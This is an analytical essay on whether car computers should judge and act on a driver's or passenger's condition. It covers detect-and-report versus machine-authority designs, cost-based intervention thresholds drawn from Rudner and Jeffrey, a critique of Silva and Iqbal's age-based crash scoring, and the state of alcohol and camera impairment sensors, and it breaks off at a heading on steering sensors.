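# Should a computer be permitted to make value judgements about human wellbeing in vehicles?

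## The question and three possible designs

When a driver slumps at the wheel on a motorway, the car's sensors may detect it before any person does. Many new cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras and other sensors to infer the driver's state from the face, eyes, body or steering. Many can also hold their lane and speed for a while unaided. Together these abilities raise the ethical and regulatory question of whether the car's computer should be permitted to judge what the driver's condition calls for and act on that judgement, or should only detect and report the condition so that a human decides. The same question applies to passengers in driverless taxis, who may stop responding with nobody else on board.

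Such drivers exist. On 14 August 2022, motorists on the Belgian E314 saw a man slumped over the wheel of a moving Renault Clio. According to *Unconscious man miraculously drives down motorway for another 15 miles* (Nozari, 2022), cruise control and lane assist kept the 41-year-old on the road, and he was still unconscious when police stopped the car. In Oklahoma, callers described a driver slumped and unresponsive in a car doing nearly 40 miles per hour with lane assist on. According to *US Man Dozes Off While Driving After Working For 20 Hours Straight* (Shirgave, 2026), he had fallen asleep after working nearly 20 hours out of 24. He woke up unharmed when a patrol officer forced the car to a stop, and was cited for inattention.

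The two men looked alike from the outside, though one may have needed a doctor and the other needed sleep. A sensor that detects only a dropped head cannot identify the cause. Impairment is reduced fitness to drive, from alcohol, drugs, fatigue or illness. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to control the vehicle or respond at all. The Oklahoma driver went from impaired to incapacitated when he fell asleep.

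### Silva and Iqbal's question

Silva and Iqbal (2018) asked nearly the same question in *Ethical Implications of Social Internet of Vehicles Systems*. The paper is about a network in which cars continually exchange data with each other and with roadside units, which are boxes of sensors and radios beside the road. Most of it covers privacy, security, fairness and liability in that network, with one paragraph on the medical question.

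In it they imagine a driver who is falling asleep, drunk or having a heart attack. They propose that the car's internal network, extended to wearable medical devices, should detect this and that the car should then take control. They base this on the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. But they observe that monitoring a person in this way means making a value judgement about human wellbeing. They ask whether anyone should allow a computer to make that decision, and whether the authorities would consent to give it such powers. They also ask whether the computer should instead only send what it has detected to a central station, where a human with authority, perhaps a police officer or a clinician, would decide.

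They do not take the question further. They write that the ethical decision in this case is "clear", and that the difficulty lies in the software that would have to make it and in whether a vehicle should make ethical decisions at all. Presumably they mean it is clear that the driver must not come to harm, but that settles little about what to do with him. Their car has also already taken control by the time they ask who should judge, and it could hardly have done so without some judgement that the driver was unfit. On a literal reading, then, the central station would decide only what happens next. They also do not choose between the officer and the clinician, who would want to know different things about the driver.

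The paper is conceptual. On this point, Silva and Iqbal contribute the question and a vocabulary for discussing it. They did not test any drivers or detectors.

### What "value judgement" means in the engineering model

The vocabulary comes from military robotics. 4D/RCS is a reference architecture, a template for how the software parts of an unmanned vehicle fit together. Albus and Barbera date it to the late 1990s, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on it with the Army Research Laboratory and the German defence ministry. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, describe a control loop with four parts, which recurs at every level from a single motor up to a battalion:

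- Sensory processing detects, measures and classifies things from sensor signals.
- World modelling maintains a best estimate of the state of the world and simulates what would follow from possible plans.
- Value judgement computes the cost, risk and benefit of those plans, and estimates how important events are and how reliable the information is.
- Behaviour generation proposes plans, selects one on the strength of its score, and carries it out.

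For the slumped driver, the loop would run roughly as follows. Sensory processing detects closed eyes and a dropped head in the camera image. The world model then estimates that the driver is incapacitated and predicts the results of driving on, stopping in the lane and pulling over. Value judgement scores each option, and behaviour generation carries out the one with the best score.

That third step is not yet a moral judgement. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991), which sets out the theory behind the architecture, writes the step as a function, E = V(S). S is a list of numbers that describe the situation, E is a list of scores, and V is the rule that turns S into E, typically by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. A score might run from −10 to +10, with −4 for bad and −7 for worse. Two systems with different weights can rate the same situation differently.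 Albus thought a machine needs such scores for any choice, even whether to turn right or left. In a 4D/RCS vehicle, the lowest levels may use them for a purpose that isn't ethical, such as finding the path with the least jerk or acceleration.

The scoring part also gets its standards from people. In Albus's account, designers, programmers and operators typically define a machine's goals and its criteria for success. In the stricter military version, a human commander decides which values set priorities, and operators can override the vehicle's behaviour. Albus and colleagues also give each vehicle a "surrogate chain of command", software that estimates what its superiors would order when the radio link fails. So even a vehicle acting alone is supposed to act on values that people gave it. A family car has no commander, and much of the dispute is about who should take that role.

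A value judgement, in the sense relevant to the driver, is a decision about what matters more, such as how to weigh a missed case against a false alarm. A false alarm flags a well person, while a missed case is a failure to flag someone who is ill or impaired. The moral question is how much weight to give each error. A computer can apply the weights, but somebody has to choose them, and the choice is reflected in the intervention threshold, the probability of illness or impairment above which the system acts or reports. A lower threshold stops more healthy drivers but leaves fewer sick ones on the road. The outcome also depends on the base rate, the share of all trips in which the condition is present. Since few trips involve a collapse at the wheel, even an accurate detector can flag more well drivers than ill ones.

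Silva and Iqbal leave open whether a computer should make value judgements, but their redesign of 4D/RCS leans heavily towards letting it. In 4D/RCS, the value judgement part evaluates, while behaviour generation chooses what to do. In the redesign, the value judgement part holds the ethical rules, audits the world model, selects an action and can directly command a change of speed or trajectory. Silva and Iqbal also propose forbidding drivers from trying to regain control after the system has taken it.

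### The crash that cannot wait

Silva and Iqbal do take a position on one case. Two children playing with a ball run in front of a car at an intersection, and the car has no time to stop. It can hit the children, skid left into an oncoming motorcycle, or skid right into a truck and perhaps injure its own passengers. Silva and Iqbal choose the truck because it would probably result in the least harm to people, and they offer a formula that scores road users by age and physical protection. They write that the value judgement in this case "cannot be subordinated to external intervention", so the vehicle has to compute the damage and act.

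They give no separate argument for this, but one reason is timing, since a car that can't brake in time can't wait for an answer from a central station either. Albus and colleagues describe planning levels that work on different time scales. The level that handles obstacle avoidance plans 5 seconds ahead and replans every half second. The level for the whole vehicle plans a minute ahead, and the one above it, which coordinates several vehicles, plans about ten minutes ahead. A swerve belongs on the shortest of these scales, while deciding whether an unconscious man needs a hospital, and which one, belongs on the longest, where there is time for a person to take part.

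The case of the slumped driver involves both sorts of decision. If his car cannot steer itself, someone or something must act within seconds. If it can, as on the E314, it may continue for miles, and the urgency depends on his medical condition and what lies ahead on the road. In either case, the argument from the crash supports letting the computer decide for the first few seconds at most.

### Detect-and-report, machine authority, and a combination

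In a detect-and-report design, the vehicle takes measurements and alerts a human, who decides what to do. The slumped driver's car would send its readings to a central station, where an officer or a clinician would try to speak to him and then decide whether to stop the car and whom to send. Until that person decides, the car keeps doing what it was doing.

Chinese police have improvised something like this with roadside cameras. Global Times' *Police wake up sleeping driver as car travels with assistance system engaged* recounts how officers on video patrol spotted a sleeping driver on the G60 expressway, traced him through his number plate, and phoned him. The call woke him, and they guided him to a service area. This worked because he could answer the phone. If he had been unconscious, the police would have needed a way to stop the car from outside. Such a system also depends on its messages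 arriving. Silva and Iqbal themselves describe a roadside unit that reports injured people after a crash, but Wi-Fi interference blocks the message. No ambulance comes, even though the unit's records show the message as sent.

Machine authority is permission for the vehicle to decide and act without human approval. If the car judged that the driver was incapacitated, it would pull over and then choose what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or driving him to a hospital. This would spare an incapacitated driver the wait for a call-centre operator, but the car could also take someone who was only asleep, like the tired man from Oklahoma, to an emergency department.

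In a combined design, the vehicle takes a fixed protective action at once and leaves later decisions to a human. The fixed action would usually be a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle automatically stops in the safest place it can reach. Some cars on sale already have a simpler version, such as the system described in Volvo Cars' *Emergency stop assist*, which stops the car in its current lane when the driver stays unresponsive. In the case of the slumped driver, the car would slow to a stop and connect to a person, who would then decide whether to send an ambulance, send a patrol car or just wake the driver.

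A Tesla owner's story from February 2026 follows this pattern, if his account is accurate. NDTV's *Tesla's Self-Driving Feature Saves Man's Life, Musk Reacts* relays a social media post by Rishi Vohra without independent confirmation. Vohra says that he passed out on a freeway and that his car detected it, slowed, switched on its hazard lights and pulled over to the shoulder. His wife, who had been on the phone with him, alerted the emergency services, and they reached him within five minutes. He told them he did not want to leave his vehicle there, and it drove him to the hospital. His account shows how decisions could be divided, with the car handling the stop and his wife, the responders and Vohra himself making the later choices.

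An Austrian case shows how much help a driver may still need after the car stops. Heute's *Drama auf A14* describes a 47-year-old who lost consciousness at the wheel. His car hit the concrete barrier several times and stopped in the exit lane for a rest area. Passers-by, including medical students and a specialist doctor, pulled him out and began resuscitation, which took about an hour to revive him. An automatic stop might have prevented the collisions with the barrier, but it would not have treated his heart.

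All three designs require a value judgement. Even a car that only reports needs a threshold for reporting, and a car that always stops for an unresponsive driver follows a decision that engineers made before the trip. The designs differ in how much people decide in advance and how much they leave to the computer or to someone on a call.

### Drivers, passengers and people outside

Silva and Iqbal want a vehicle to be aware of its driver and passengers, and of the pedestrians, animals and other vehicles around it. Their medical question concerns only the driver, and an answer for drivers will not necessarily apply to anyone else.

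A driver who is unfit to drive endangers other people, so taking control from him protects them as well as him. This makes the intervention easier to defend than one that serves only his own welfare. Interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good is paternalism, which needs a separate justification. The safety of everyone else on the road is a reason for a car to stop a drunk driver, but it is a much weaker reason for the car to then take him to a hospital he does not want to visit.

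A passenger in a driverless vehicle isn't driving, so if she stops responding, the car drives as well as before and her condition endangers nobody else on the road. The only reason to intervene is that she may need help. She may also just be asleep, which is reasonable in a taxi. The human in the loop is likely to be a remote assistant, a company employee who can see into the vehicle or speak to its occupants. Silva and Iqbal had two other professions in mind for their central station.

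People outside the vehicle have not agreed to any of this, and both kinds of error can hurt them. A drunk driver whom the system misses may run them over, and a car that stops in a live lane because its healthy driver looked ill may cause the collision that stopping was meant to prevent. They are also the people most exposed in the crash dilemma: the two children, the motorcyclist and the truck driver. Silva and Iqbal insist that the vehicle must judge alone when these people are in its path and there is no time to ask anyone. Neither condition applies when the computer is assessing a passenger asleep on the back seat.

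## Where the value judgement lies and how it is put into numbers

The software responds to a slumped driver in three steps. It first estimates the probability that he is incapacitated and not just looking down at his phone, say 30%. It then compares that estimate with the intervention threshold. If the estimate is higher, it takes the action its designers attached to the threshold, such as sounding a chime, calling an operator or braking.

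Engineers can check a system's probability estimates against records. If it gives 30% to each of a thousand drivers, about 300 of them should turn out to be incapacitated. They cannot check in this way whether 20% is the right threshold for the system to act. An engineer who would prefer 5% may agree with every estimate but mind missed cases more, or needless stops less. The value judgement therefore lies mainly in the threshold, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats as a setting that reflects the priorities of an application. The judgement also depends on the action. A chime does a well driver very little harm, whereas an emergency stop on a motorway might kill him, so the same 30% may justify a chime but not a stop.

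### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science argued about a similar division of labour in the 1950s, with scientists instead of machines. Richard Rudner set out one side in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their own biases to work. Rudner thought these arguments weak because a critic can answer that such choices and biases lie outside the scientific method, so he looked for a value judgement inside it.

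Rudner argues that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide that the evidence is strong enough before accepting one. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad". Someone testing a drug for a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner applies the same reasoning to the 5% significance level in statistics, which he reads as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic detonation, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

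"This driver is incapacitated" is also a hypothesis. A car that flags a driver treats the hypothesis as true on incomplete evidence, and somebody decided beforehand how much evidence was enough.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked the premise that scientists accept hypotheses at all. He imagined testing a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finding no active virus. The result gives some probability that the whole batch is safe, which could be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for every use therefore serves one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for less demanding uses. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

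The police officer and the clinician in Silva and Iqbal's central station are in a similar position to the vet and the doctor. An officer who wants a dangerous car off the road might send a patrol at a 5% chance that the driver is incapacitated, while a clinician with few ambulances might not send one until the chance reaches 40%. Each can apply their own threshold if the car transmits a probability such as "30%", but not if it transmits only "driver incapacitated", because the car has then already applied one threshold for both of them.

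Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 30%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

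For a car, the regress seems less worrying than for science in general. Engineers can compare a stated 30% with what happened to the drivers, and an error of a point or two will rarely change what an officer does. The form of the message raises a more practical version of the problem. A screen in a police station can show a number, a colour or a word, and whoever chooses the colour scheme also chooses the thresholds at which the colour changes. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must communicate results.

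### The argument applied to classifiers

Rudner was worried about what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, turns out to be wrong and does harm. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) applied the argument to binary classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes such as ill and well. Karaca argues that designers build some of this risk into a classifier before anybody uses it.

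In the main example, a bank's program multiplies each fact about a loan applicant, such as income or savings, by a weight, adds up the results, and approves the loan if the total exceeds a threshold. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and the threshold to minimize the total error on past customers. But to add up errors of different kinds, someone has to decide how bad each kind is. Two banks with the same records can end up with different programs, because a bank that fears bad loans will treat approving a risky customer as the worse error, while a bank that wants to lend more will treat turning away a safe one as worse.

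A driver monitoring system that outputs only "fit" or "unfit" would reflect its makers' priorities in the same way. An officer who received the result couldn't separate it from those priorities, because the system would give no probability to reconsider.

Designers who don't specify how bad each error is still make a value judgement, because training then counts both errors as equally bad. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* makes a similar point about accuracy, the share of cases a program gets right. Anyone who compares programs by accuracy has implicitly decided how bad each error is, often without noticing. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare condition, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right on almost every trip but would miss everyone who collapsed.

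Deciding that a system works well enough to sell is a similar judgement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the programs scored poorly. Governments might miss out on better policies if observers wrongly concluded that such outcomes are hard to predict, or might trust algorithms that harm people if observers wrongly concluded the opposite. The paper argues that weighing these risks "inevitably involves value judgments".

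It is less clear how far values influence the probability itself. Karaca quotes the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argues that a probability also depends on accepting certain data, background knowledge and models. For instance, someone has to label the training videos for a driver monitoring system and decide whether a driver whose eyes closed for two seconds was asleep. Eric Winsberg made a related argument about climate models, and Wendy Parker answered that it exaggerates the influence of social values on the estimates. Her answer seems roughly right for cars, because labelling may shift an estimate somewhat, but the threshold can determine whether that estimate triggers an alarm at all.

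### Whether a car that only reports escapes the argument

Whether detect-and-report follows Jeffrey's proposal depends on when the car sends its message. It appears to follow it, since the car supplies the information and a human supplies the values.

Suppose the car contacts the central station only when the probability of incapacitation passes 20%. The officer then decides only about drivers above 20%. The station never hears about a driver at 15%, and his car drives on because the engineers who set the threshold decided this in advance. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* describes the same arrangement as typical for software in general. The program applies its prediction if its confidence is above a set level, and otherwise falls back on a default or asks a human. Asking a human is therefore another action with its own threshold.

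The only exception to this argument is a car that sends its probabilities continuously and never decides when to alert anyone. Such a car is possible but awkward, because no operator can watch ten thousand changing numbers. Somebody will therefore program the station's screen to turn the high ones red, which again sets a threshold. Without such a rule, the operator will presumably start with the highest number and work down. The threshold is then the probability of the last driver she has time for, which will be higher at rush hour than on a quiet night. Nobody has chosen that threshold, which seems worse than choosing one openly.

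*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives a stricter rule for when a machine should not decide. Its test questions describe a choice, such as whether to insure a machine that may fail, and some of them omit the cost of one of the errors. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the correct answer is to report a probability, flag the missing cost and make no decision. A detector would lack a cost in the same way if its makers had never settled how bad a needless stop is. But a moving car can't really abstain, because if it neither stops nor calls anyone, it keeps going, just as it would if it had judged the driver to be well.

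### From the costs of error to a threshold

Once someone has stated the two losses, a short calculation gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that the driver is incapacitated, C_false the loss from acting when he is well, and C_miss the loss from not acting when he is incapacitated. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

- If the car acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
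- If the car does not act, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_miss.

Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Collecting the terms that contain p gives the rule that the car should act when

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

This is a special case of the general rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false positive. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for allocating donated kidneys and writes it as 1/(1 + β), where β is that ratio.

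If a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for stopping is 1/5, or 20%. Suppose a hundred drivers each have a 20% chance of being incapacitated, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm. Stopping all of them causes about 80 false alarms, or 80 units of harm. Stopping none of them leads to about 20 missed cases at 4 units each, which is also 80. The two policies are equally bad at 20%, and stopping is better above it.

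If missing an incapacitated driver is 50 times as bad as stopping a well one, the threshold for stopping is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability that the driver is incapacitated. About one in 51 drivers right at that threshold is incapacitated, so whoever picks the ratio of 50 accepts stopping about 50 well drivers there for each incapacitated one.

A threshold of 50% is correct only if the two errors are equally bad, but classifiers often use it anyway. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls this a convention without a clear principle behind it. It adds that panels that write clinical guidelines generally recommend other thresholds when the two errors matter differently, for instance for preventive treatment of healthy women at risk of breast cancer. The threshold can also be above 50%, as in the main results of the kidney paper, where a β of 0.5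 gives a threshold of two thirds.

Stopping in a live lane is dangerous even when the driver is unconscious, so a correct decision can still do harm. The formula still works if C_false is how much worse it is to stop a well driver than to let him drive on, and C_miss is how much worse it is to leave an incapacitated driver at the wheel than to stop him. Jeffrey likewise observed that ratios of such differences are enough to choose between two actions.

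These differences vary along the road. Suppose that leaving an incapacitated driver at the wheel is 50 units worse than stopping him. Pulling a well driver onto an empty hard shoulder might be 1 unit worse than letting him drive on, which gives a threshold of about 2%. Stopping him in a live lane might be 12.5 units worse, which raises the threshold to 20%. A stop in a live lane would probably also help the incapacitated driver less, which would raise the threshold further. Both cases worked out above could therefore apply to the same car on one trip.

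The ratio also affects which detector a manufacturer should buy. Imagine two detectors tried on the same 1,000 drivers. Detector A gives 10 false alarms and misses 2 people, while detector B gives 30 false alarms and misses 1. Multiplying the misses by the ratio and adding the false alarms gives each detector a total cost:

| Missed case compared with a false alarm | Detector A | Detector B | Better choice |
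|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 12 | 31 | A |
| 4 times as bad | 18 | 34 | A |
| 50 times as bad | 110 | 80 | B |

An engineer who says that detector A is simply better has already taken a position on the ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* addresses this by reporting results for seven values of β, fixed in advance and ranging from 0.1 to 9. Carmakers could do the same, so that a regulator who disagreed with their ratio could see how the results would change.

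A regulator could also work backwards from the threshold to the value judgement behind it. A threshold of t implies that a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 90%, that ratio is one ninth, which implies that the designers would rather miss eight incapacitated drivers than stop one well driver, though they may never have thought of it in those terms.

This assumes that p is a true probability that already accounts for how rarely drivers collapse. A camera's raw score may not be one, and only measured error rates can show how far off it is. The formula also doesn't determine whether the ratio should be 4 or 50.

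### Wellbeing as a number

Silva and Iqbal wanted the vehicle to calculate the values as well. They begin with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, a measure of lost health for which they cite the World Health Organization. It is the sum of two quantities:

**DALY = YLL + YLD**

YLL is the years of life lost to premature death, counted against a standard life expectancy. If a crash kills someone who could have expected to live another 40 years, the YLL is 40. YLD is the years lost to disability by people who survive with an injury or illness. To add the two together, someone has to make another value judgement about what fraction of a healthy year is lost in a year lived with a given injury.

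Silva and Iqbal use DALYs because a collision may injure people without killing them, and a count of lives does not distinguish injury from death. They cite a virtual-reality driving experiment in which participants chose to hit adults rather than children, partly because adults are less likely to die in a crash.

For the slumped driver, DALYs could in principle supply C_miss, as the healthy years he would lose if nobody intervened. They are much less useful for C_false. A well driver who is stopped needlessly loses half an hour and control over his journey, and suffers some embarrassment, but none of these is a loss of health. If the stop itself were perfectly safe, C_false would be zero in DALYs, so the threshold would also be zero and the car would have to stop everyone who had any chance of being ill. To set a usable threshold, a designer has to find a value for time and freedom somewhere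 else.

Silva and Iqbal have a different complaint about DALYs. They think that a measure based on life expectancy may suit epidemiology better than split-second decisions, and they note that it leaves out vehicle safety and crash forces. So they propose a simplified score, which they apply to crash dilemmas and not to the drunk or sick driver. It works as follows:

1. Each person gets an age score: 5 for infancy, 4 for childhood, 3 for adolescence and early adulthood, 2 for adulthood and 1 for mature adulthood.
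2. The vehicle's computer divides the age score by a safety rating. The safest cars have a rating of 5, after the American five-star crash ratings. Motorcycles and bicycles have 0.5 to 1.5, and a pedestrian has 0.1.
3. It adds up the results for everyone in a vehicle.
4. It multiplies the sum by the estimated force of the crash.
5. For each possible collision, it adds the figures for the two parties, and it chooses the collision with the lowest total.

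A child on foot scores 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 units, and an infant in the safest type of car scores 1. People with less protection score higher, so the vehicle gives more priority to avoiding them. This is reasonable when the choice is between a pedestrian and a car, but odd when it is between two cars. Two young adults and a child score 5 units in a two-star car and 2 in a five-star car, so buying the safer car would make them the preferred target.

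Goodall (2014) had already described the choice more generally in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*. The vehicle would list the possible outcomes of each path it could take, multiply each outcome's severity by its probability, and add up the products for each path. Goodall considered the outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically and severity the "most morally difficult component". In his example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. He asks whether it matters how many passengers the bus has and whether they are adults or children, and he doubts that there is ethical agreement on such questions. Silva and Iqbal use their age scores for severity. They have no separate term for probability, though the force and the safety rating presumably stand in for it.

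### Recomputing Silva and Iqbal's example

Silva and Iqbal apply their score to the two children who run into the road. The car has a safety rating of 2 and carries two young adults and a child, so it scores (3 + 3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 units. The two children on foot score 80 units together. The truck and the motorcycle both have a safety rating of 1, so the adult driving the truck scores 2 and the young adult on the motorcycle scores 3. The crash force is 500 newtons in every case, so the car's figure is 5 × 500 = 2,500. Their stated rule is to add the absolute values of the two colliding parties' figures.

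| The car hits | Units of those hit | Units × 500 | Sum with the car's 2,500 | Difference from the car's 2,500 | Total in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two children | 80 | 40,000 | 42,500 | 37,500 | 42,500 |
| Truck | 2 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Motorcycle | 3 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,000 | None |

The two totals in the text do not follow from one rule. Addition gives the printed 42,500 for the children, but it gives 3,500 for the truck, not the printed 1,500. The error may come from subtracting instead of adding, or from confusing the total with the motorcyclist's own figure, which is also 1,500.

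If every total is calculated by addition, the truck still has the lowest total and Silva and Iqbal's choice doesn't change. If every total is calculated by subtraction, the motorcycle has the lowest total, at 1,000, and the car would hit the motorcyclist. Subtraction makes no sense as a measure of harm, since an injury in one vehicle doesn't cancel an injury in the other. But a programmer who adjusted the software until it reproduced the printed figure for the truck could end up using subtraction.

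Even with the correct sums, the choice of the truck over the motorcycle has a weak basis. The car adds 5 units to every total, and the truck and the motorcycle have the same force and safety rating, so only the age score separates them. The formula selects the truck because its driver is an adult and the motorcyclist is a young adult. If the two exchanged ages, it would select the motorcycle. Earlier in the paper, Silva and Iqbal give a much better reason for choosing the truck, which is that its driver would probably suffer little injury, if any. The calculation leaves this out because it gives both vehicles a safety rating of 1. If the motorcycle had a rating of 1.5, the top of Silva and Iqbal's range, it would tie with the truck.

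Silva and Iqbal say the calculation has the advantage that others can replicate it and review it in a court of law. This is partly right, because the inputs and the rule are in print and a reader can find the mistake in the example, which would be much harder with an unexplained output from a neural network. But a court that replicated the example would get 3,500 where its designers printed 1,500, and would then have to establish which rule the car's software had used. If the software had used addition, the court could confirm that the car followed its formula. The truck driver's lawyer would presumably then ask why his client counted for 2 and the motorcyclist for 3, which repeating the calculation would not explain.

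### The objection to scoring people by age

Under this scheme, an infant counts five times as much as a mature adult with the same protection. The objection is that two people who face the same danger have an equal claim to be spared it, whatever their ages. The safety rating reflects danger, since a pedestrian is easier to hurt than someone in a car, but the age score applies in full even when both people would suffer the same injury.

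*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary coffee machine that selects its own customers and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet people could fairly regard this as discrimination. Someone has to watch the machine to discover the pattern, whereas Silva and Iqbal write the ranking by age into the specification.

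Some people think age matters. A child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner does, and YLL is designed to count those years. Evans and colleagues mention that designers might adopt a rule that always puts the safety of child pedestrians before the safety or comfort of passengers. But such a rule gives special protection to one group and treats all adults equally, while a five-step scale also ranks young adults above middle-aged ones, which is harder to defend. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any weighing of people by personal features such as age.

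The age categories would also be hard to apply in practice. Silva and Iqbal don't say at what age one category ends and the next begins, and in their example a single boundary decides who gets hit. The car would have to judge within a fraction of a second which side of that boundary a motorcyclist in a helmet falls on.

For the slumped driver, age could enter the threshold calculation through either p or C_miss. If older drivers collapse more often, a dropped head is stronger evidence of illness at 75 than at 25, and p should reflect that. This is a factual claim that can be checked against records. Silva and Iqbal's age score, however, gives a mature adult half the score of an adult. Using it in C_miss would reduce a ratio of 50 for the adult to 25 for the older driver, and raise the threshold from about 2% to nearly 4%. The car would then need more evidence before helping the older driver,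 because his life is counted as worth less.

In medicine, thresholds sometimes depend on age. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* cites recommendations on colorectal cancer screening that imply higher thresholds for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75, presumably because screening does older patients less good or more harm. That judgement compares two outcomes for the same patient. A car could make a similar comparison for its driver, without having to rank him against anyone else, if a sudden stop were riskier for a frail person.

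## What a vehicle can detect about a person and how often it is wrong

To use the threshold rule, a car must use sensors to estimate the probability that its driver is drunk, asleep or ill. Two measured rates indicate how reliable the result is. Sensitivity is the share of impaired drivers the system flags, so at 90% sensitivity it misses one in ten impaired drivers. Specificity is the share of unimpaired drivers it does not flag, so at 90% specificity it wrongly flags one in ten unimpaired drivers.

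Sensors measure things related to fitness to drive, rather than fitness itself. A breath sensor measures alcohol, and the law sets the limit above which a driver counts as unfit. A camera or steering sensor records behaviour, and software infers the cause. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, a report that the US road safety agency NHTSA sent to Congress in December 2024, calls the first approach direct sensing and the second indirect sensing. It cites a review of 331 technologies that found no product on sale that could estimate a driver's alcohol level, or identify alcohol impairment, during a drive.

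### Alcohol in breath and skin

NHTSA judged the most advanced of the 331 to be those that measure alcohol through the breath or the skin. Much of this work comes from the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), a research programme that NHTSA and the car industry set up in 2008. Its breath sensor uses infrared light to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide in exhaled breath (NHTSA, 2024). The carbon dioxide matters because the driver's breath mixes with cabin air before it reaches the sensor. Undiluted breath contains a known concentration of the gas, so if the sensor reads a tenth of that, the breath is diluted tenfold and the software multiplies the alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten, so measuring alcohol this way is harder than measuring it in breath blown into a tube.

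Alcohol sensors that the driver blows into through a tube already work. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) mentions interlocks that stop a car from starting if the driver's alcohol level is above 0.02 g/dL, a quarter of the usual US limit of 0.08 g/dL. Only people with a drink-driving conviction have to use them. A sensor for everyone would have to be passive, meaning it works without the driver doing anything.

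The touch sensor shines light into the skin and estimates alcohol from the light that returns. DADSS has demonstrated this in the laboratory, and says that a supplier's consortium independently validated the approach in 2025. These results are encouraging, but they don't provide an error rate for cars on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the US carmakers' trade association, told NHTSA that touch sensors were neither passive nor robust enough for cars yet, and that tests of breath sensors had produced some false positives.

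The association also said that cabin size, open windows and passengers who have been drinking can distort a breath reading. A passive sensor could wrongly flag a sober driver who is taking three drunk friends home, as road safety campaigns ask people to do.

The breath sensor is also behind schedule. In December 2024, NHTSA expected a design to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025, with another 18 to 24 months needed to build it into vehicles. DADSS now expects a commercially ready design in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

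### Cameras

Many cars already have cameras, mostly to detect drowsiness and inattention. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) describes a system that runs on a low-cost hobbyist computer. For each video frame, a neural network scores 17 behaviours, such as texting, yawning and closed eyes, from 0 to 1. The system raises an alert only when the same behaviour scores at least 0.75 in every frame for about a second, so blinks and brief gestures don't trigger it.

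A lower score or a shorter delay would catch a sleeping driver sooner but also flag more people squinting into the sun.

Normal driving dominates the training images, so Ahsani and Khalaj gave rare behaviours such as sleeping extra weight. This helps the network detect sleeping drivers, but it can also push their scores above the true probability, so a score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean a 75% chance that the driver is asleep.

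Ahsani and Khalaj used about 800,000 labelled images and set aside a tenth for testing. The drivers and vehicles in the test images did not appear in the training set, which is good practice because a network can otherwise learn to recognise particular faces. They also tried the system in moving vehicles and reported its speed and, qualitatively, how stable its alerts were. A regulator could not work out from either result how many false alarms a driver would get in a month.

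Alcohol impairment is harder for a camera to detect than closed eyes. Developers hope to infer it from glances, facial features and the car's movements, but by February 2026 NHTSA had identified only one announcement of an effort to bring such a system to production vehicles. The carmakers' association says a camera system cannot judge the type of impairment unless it can see where the face and eyes point and whether the eyes are open, so a hat, a mask or some sunglasses may stop it from working.

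### Steering and lane position

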